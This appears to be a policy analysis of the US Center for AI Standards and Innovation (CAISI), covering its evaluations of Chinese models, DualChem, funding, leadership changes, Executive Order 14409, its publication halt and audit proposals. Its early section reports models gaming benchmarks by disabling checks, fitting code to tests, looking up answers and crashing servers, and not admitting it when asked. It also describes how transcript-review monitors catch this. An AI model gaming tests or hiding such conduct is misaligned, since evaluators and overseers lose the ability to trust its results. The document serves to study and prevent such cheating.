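A tester may overestimate the ability of an agent that has found a way around the task. After the first DeepSeek report, CAISI searched its old test records for such cases. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, so testers do not have to decide whether the model knew it was doing something wrong.

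The table shows how often the two kinds of cheating CAISI describes led to success. The first two rows cover solution contamination, and the last two cover grader gaming.

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
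| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The rates behind these averages differ between models and tasks. CAISI found that all five cases in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated successfully on 1% of its 498 tasks. In one case, it was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it switched off the check instead. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess Cybench answers at least once, and none succeeded.

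CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three language models read each test record. The reviewers received the intended solution, the original score, and a list of known cheats for that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases that averaged at least 5. Staff then checked every successful case by hand.

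CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises testers to start with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases that reviewers miss. When its three reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule in the instructions. It found that reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. They probably still missed some cheating, so CAISI presents its percentages as lower bounds. CAISI has since helped shape Inspect Scout, a free tool for this work.

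CAISI's main remedies for test designers are:

- **Limit internet access.** CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, since real attackers do both.
- **Write exact rules.** An old CVE-Bench rule banned looking up any further details of the flaw, though real researchers often download a program's source code. The new rules allow that, ban published attacks, and say that crashing the server by other means counts as failure.
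- **Enforce the rules.** If only some models obey a rule that nobody enforces, the test penalises them for it. Testers can discard runs that break the rules, or have a model mark them as failures.
- **Remove clues and add hidden checks.** Testers should delete old project histories that contain the fix, and run extra tests that the agent cannot see.
- **Publish the conditions.** CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this by reading other evaluators' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting.

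CAISI's percentages come from models that are now well over a year old. According to CyberScoop, the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often left it out, so a reviewer has to examine what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

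Chinese developers also have to guard against models cheating on tests. Z.ai says on its *GLM-5.3* page that it removed project histories and restricted web access in one of its own tests to prevent this. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model breaking instructions in a separate evaluation.

### DualChem

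CAISI also helps build benchmarks for others to use. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement that it and CAISI announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

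The questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise by their wording. The wording of a question about how to make a certain protein does not show whether the request is harmful, because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly, with a margin of error of about four points on the 600 questions. The models judged the severity of questions very differently from experts, and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

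That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because many dual-use questions deserve an answer, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. A more worrying result concerns which questions the models refused. Scale's researchers expected more refusals for questions rated high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship. Making a model more cautious in general would not fix this, because it would then refuse harmless questions too.

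Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem measures only part of this, because it tests the models' answers and not what people achieve with them. Scale keeps the data private, so outsiders cannot check the answer key. The company hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, which gives it a commercial interest in the method's success.

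### How the reports compare with CAISI's own guidance

The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports came out after CAISI's draft guide to benchmark testing, and both follow much of it. CAISI used the same budgets and scaffold for all models on most agent tests, reproduced a known result before trusting its setup, and described its settings in useful detail. It also generally qualified its conclusions well, writing, for example, that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at release.

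The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend. CAISI kept using SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 over faulty tasks and memorised answers. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scores 89.6% on it, above the ceiling of roughly 84% that OpenAI's audit implied for a model without prior knowledge of the tasks. Some of the tasks judged faulty may be solvable after all, but memorisation is at least as likely an explanation. All five models in that report scored between 95% and 100% on the three maths tests, so the maths results do very little to distinguish the best models.

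Elicitation was uneven in at least one case. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI does not say whether it looked for equally suitable prompts for the other models. The shared scaffold makes comparisons fairer, but it may understate the abilities of models that work better in their developers' own software. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to its prompts, scaffold and budgets.

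The safeguard tests also compared models under different conditions. CAISI tested American models with their developers' external filters switched on and Chinese models without any, because someone who downloads a model gets no filters. This is realistic for an agency that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but the results do not show how well Z.ai's online service, which may have filters, would resist misuse.

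The standard errors in the GLM-5.2 report seem to repeat a mistake that NIST AI 800-3 helps evaluators avoid. GLM-5.2's score on the 30 OTIS-AIME problems is 98.6%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Those figures match 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven tries at each problem, if every try counts as independent:

√(0.986 × 0.014 / 210) = 0.8 points

The effect is small there because nearly every answer was right. It could be much larger on ExploitBench, where each of the 41 flaws has up to 16 milestones. The published standard errors match what three runs would give if every milestone were an independent result. But an agent that gets stuck early misses all the later milestones, so the results within a run are correlated, and the true margins of error are probably much wider.

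This may explain a discrepancy between the two July reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24%. The difference is nearly three times the stated error, so chance seems an unlikely cause, but a difference of this size would be unremarkable if the true error were two or three points. The two institutes may also have changed the settings, but they did not explain the difference.

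Small samples also limit the Kimi K3 report. One success in ten attempts on the simulated network is compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 40%, by the Wilson formula. The average number of steps is more informative, but the report gives no margin of error for it.

In its advice on cheating, CAISI asks evaluators who report results for agents to describe how they reviewed transcripts. Its own reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not describe any such review or state what internet access the agents had. CAISI may well have done the reviews, but readers would want to know how many successes it discarded, because every model in the AI Security Institute's tests tried to cheat.

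Outsiders can repeat part of the work, because the Chinese models, CAISI's testing software and most of the benchmarks are public. They cannot repeat the hijacking test, the safeguard tests or PortBench, where some of the largest gaps appear. In May CAISI promised a full description of PortBench and of how it calculates its ratings. The GLM-5.2 report explains the ratings somewhat better, but CAISI does not appear to have published either full description by early December. For example, PortBench gives partial credit, but the rating equation treats each task as either solved or not solved, and CAISI has not explained how it converts the partial scores. It could answer that question, and most of the others, without releasing any test tasks.

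## Staff, money, authority and the right to publish

A body that tests AI models needs skilled staff, computing power and early access to the models, as well as sound methods. It also needs enough independence to report results that the government or the developers dislike. CAISI has capable people but little money and no legal power to make developers provide their models. Since June 2026, it has apparently also lacked full control over what it publishes.

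### People and money

In December 2025 CAISI was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts for its offices in San Francisco and Washington. AI companies compete for the same people and usually pay much more. Even so, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* ranks CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. CAISI does not appear to publish its headcount. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) report that some staff had left.

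Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's funding that year at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full $10 million appropriation would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI counts 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan alone, so even $15 million comes to less than $900,000 per task. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, does not appear to be public.

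Money also limits which tests CAISI can run. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. An unreleased model is worth stealing, so a developer will hesitate to hand over a copy unless the tester can protect it. Without such a facility, a tester has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to see them. The tester also usually cannot examine the model's inner workings.

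The table compares CAISI with the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly using Transformer's account from July 2026.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | No published figure | More than three times as many as CAISI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

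The UK figure is an estimate from two published ratios, which roughly agree. The AP put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies almost $90 million.

The last row is suggestive but weaker evidence, because a developer decides whose findings to mention in its own report, and CAISI may have passed on findings that the company or the government kept private. But the British institute clearly has the resources to test more models in greater depth, and the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing. CAISI therefore depends partly on a foreign government for what it knows about American models.

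### Changes of leadership

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running NIST. The AP reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

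Meanwhile, control of CAISI was moving to the White House. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited OSTP director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage CAISI. It also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The AP's account a few weeks later was less specific. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

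Critics told the AP that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, and Britain's experience gives this view some support. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of Britain's signals intelligence agency became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Transformer considers these connections a source of influence. Closeness to political leaders can help a testing body, but the benefit depends on whether those leaders let it report bad news.

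CAISI has had trouble influencing decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. Outsiders can't measure influence inside a government with much confidence, but no law obliges a federal official or an AI company to act on CAISI's findings.

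### How CAISI gets models

CAISI tests open-weight models by downloading them, as anybody can. To test a commercial model before its release, it needs the developer's consent.

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agreements gave NIST a framework for receiving each company's major new models before and after release. They did not require anyone to publish the evaluation results, and they did not cover other leading developers.

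CAISI filled part of that gap on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before release and "targeted research" on what models can do and how to secure them. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. In a statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Fall said the agreements would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment".

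The administration did not disclose the terms, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the three agreements without explanation. It is unclear how long CAISI gets with each model, whether it can inspect a model's internal activity, and whether a company can stop it from publishing.

According to a later report, UK AISI and CAISI also ran closed American models in their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so at least some developers must have given the two institutes more access than an ordinary customer gets.

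But all of this is voluntary. A developer can refuse to sign, and nothing public suggests a penalty for signing and later withdrawing. A developer could also submit a model two days before launch, leaving time for automated benchmarks but not for careful red-teaming. Most large developers have reasons to cooperate, though these are weakest for a company that expects an embarrassing result. Free expert testing can reveal faults before customers find them, and the export controls in June showed that the government has other ways to apply pressure.

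### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave an important part of AI testing to other agencies. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of two tasks, both due within 60 days.

The first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several officials. NIST's director is consulted on the section as a whole but is not named as one of the officials consulted on this decision. The order does not mention CAISI.

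The other task was to create a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether its model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

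Developers can offer less than the thirty-day maximum. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and a good deal of red-teaming, but far too short for a large human uplift study. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could miss dangers if major developers declined to join, officials defined covered models too narrowly or reviews were too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations.

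The order covers only cyber capabilities. In late November NIST still listed cyber, biological and chemical risks among those CAISI tests for, so a developer with a new model may have to deal with CAISI about biology and with both CAISI and the NSA about hacking. According to Reuters, CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, though many details were still secret in August.

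### The reported halt and Senator Budd's letter

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The story, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order. The instruction does not appear to be public, so its exact scope is unknown.

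Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. He argued that its reports on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers do better work. He also praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or attack it with malicious prompts and corrupted data. He asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

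The order calls for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Budd also wrote that it lets the NSA's director decide when to share them, but the text is less clear, because it reserves to the director only the decision about which models are covered.

CAISI then resumed publishing. Its main publications after the reported halt were:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
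|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK | A Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | A Chinese model |
| 16 October | Practices for AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Advice to laboratories |
| 24 November | Draft guide to uplift studies | Advice to evaluators |

The AP's statement in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, but it is much closer to the truth for American models. None of the reports on NIST's list since June is about an American model, though CAISI's reports include some for comparison. The closest to an exception is DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that CAISI helped create, but Scale AI published those results.

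The instruction's effect is less clear. CAISI's three full model reports between September 2025 and the halt were also about Chinese models, although its work on cheating did name an OpenAI model. Its last full report on a pre-release test of an American model covered a joint test with the UK in late 2024. In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, so it was keeping most of its results private well before it was reportedly told to. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to release, but no public evidence shows which ones.

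### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a model's hacking ability can help attackers by showing them which model to use, which tools and prompts make it perform best, and which kinds of software it breaks most easily. Defenders need time to fix their systems before these details become public. The same order created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and publishing too early could undo that work.

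Secrecy also protects the tests. The NSA can build tasks from undisclosed vulnerabilities and methods, which makes the tasks more realistic and keeps them out of training data. Even a list of the skills that make a model "covered" might show a foreign intelligence service what the NSA fears most. Developers who knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it.

Developers share unreleased models voluntarily, and they will share less if rivals could learn the models' weaknesses from a government report. A tester that publishes everything may soon be able to test only models already on sale. A secret warning is better for public safety than no warning.

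However, secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats give attackers a valuable target.

### The case for openness

Measurement becomes reliable when other people can check it. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified after researchers around the world had used the benchmark for well over a year. Readers can tell that some of CAISI's margins of error look too small only because CAISI published them. A classified test has only a few cleared reviewers, who may all miss the same problems.

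Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at 20 successes on a set of 40 hacking tasks. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would still reach 20 by luck in nearly a third of tests. A good tester would notice this and run more tasks or repeat them. If the NSA did not, a developer could face a month of review because of chance, or a dangerous model could avoid review, and nobody outside the agency would find out.

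Classified scores also don't help a hospital choosing between two American models, or the benefits agency choosing a chatbot. Both have to rely on what the developers choose to publish. Publishing only on Chinese models makes CAISI look like an advocate for American companies, which makes its reports on Chinese models less credible even when they are accurate.

Some information is plainly too dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on unpatched software, and test tasks should stay private while testers still use them. Neither is a reason to withhold a summary of how a model performed once the model is on sale, because the summary can leave out sensitive details. The Kimi K3 report, published a few days before the planned release of the model's weights, included success rates but no attack instructions. It also reported that the strongest American models achieved the most serious kind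 of break-in on about 20 of 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved none. If officials consider that figure safe to publish as a comparison, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous in a report on the American models themselves.

Confidentiality explains the difference better than security does. CAISI can test an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission, but it depends on American developers for early access and may have agreed to keep their results confidential. CAISI and the developers could agree on publication terms in advance, including a fixed delay and a short list of reasons for removing text. CAISI could then keep its access and still publish a summary of every test after the model goes on sale. Covering every test matters because publishing only selected results can give a false impression, even if each result is accurate.

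### What independent evaluators need

Evaluators outside government have many of the same problems. They need deeper access than a customer gets, including records of a model's reasoning and versions of the model with its safeguards removed. They also need funding that does not depend on pleasing the company they are testing, and the right to publish without its approval.

Evaluators also need legal protection. An evaluator who tries to make a commercial model misbehave may be breaking the terms of service, and the developer can close the account or sue. The risk is greater in cyber tests, where an agent might reach a real computer by mistake. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, and includes no exception for research. Prosecutors would probably focus on criminals, but a small non-profit may not want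 to rely on their judgement. A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as staying within a stated scope and reporting flaws privately before publishing them. A company can offer one for its own products, but only Congress can change the criminal law. In both cases, the rules must be strict enough that an attacker who gets caught cannot claim to be a researcher.

### A federal clearinghouse for auditors

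The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from late September, focuses on who pays and chooses evaluators. Developers now test their own models or pick outside firms to do it, and those firms know they might lose the next contract if they write a harsh report. The federation points out that car makers, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies cannot certify their own products in this way.

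Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opt in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use them to support the auditing industry. The clearinghouse would also assign an auditor to each job, so developers could no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work. The federation prefers federal oversight of private auditors to testing by an agency because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

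The main weakness is that participation would be opt-in. A developer with a troubling model has the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or government buyers insist on an audit. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who can replace CAISI's director might be able to pressure its leaders too. When accrediting firms, the clearinghouse could check for competent staff and conflicts of interest, but without universal AI tests, it would struggle to specify which tests a firm should run.

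### Putting CAISI into law

CAISI exists because successive administrations chose to keep it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would make CAISI permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

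An authorisation only sets a maximum, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even if Congress appropriated the full $20 million, that would be about a quarter of the AI Security Institute's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by appropriators. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts CAISI may hire. Roll Call's account suggests that the committee postponed decisions on both staff and money. On the same day, the committee approved several bills that would give NIST more work, including a programme to track flaws in AI systems.

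Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do its current work slightly better. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would not require developers to submit models, and officials could still keep findings private unless Congress required them to publish.

A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models, and leading developers would have to hire one of them. That requirement avoids the problem with an opt-in system, but developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations. Obernolte and his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, had not introduced the full bill when Transformer reported on it in July. The draft lost the support of most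 Democrats because it would also override many state AI laws.

The White House may prefer to let industry supervise itself. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Trump's new AI czar, may allow leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have plenty of expertise and could probably start work sooner than a new agency, but it would be writing rules for its own founders, so an outside body would have to check its work. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the voluntary safety pact it made with AI companies in September.

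### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have meanwhile begun to give some outsiders much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

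Embedded evaluators can see what a test before release would miss, such as how a model behaved during training or how staff responded to a warning. METR's publication rights at Anthropic are also clearer than what is known of CAISI's. Embedding evaluators is the most practical of the arrangements for access and publication, and the only one already operating.

Bank examiners get their authority from law, so a bank cannot choose them or send them away, but Anthropic and OpenAI selected their evaluators, agreed the terms with them and could decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator that has reorganised its work around access to one company may hesitate to publish something that could end that access. METR works inside both companies, so a mistake or dispute at one small organisation could weaken outside scrutiny of two leading developers. Developers also face no consequence for refusing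 to admit evaluators, and an embedded evaluator cannot order any company to delay a release.
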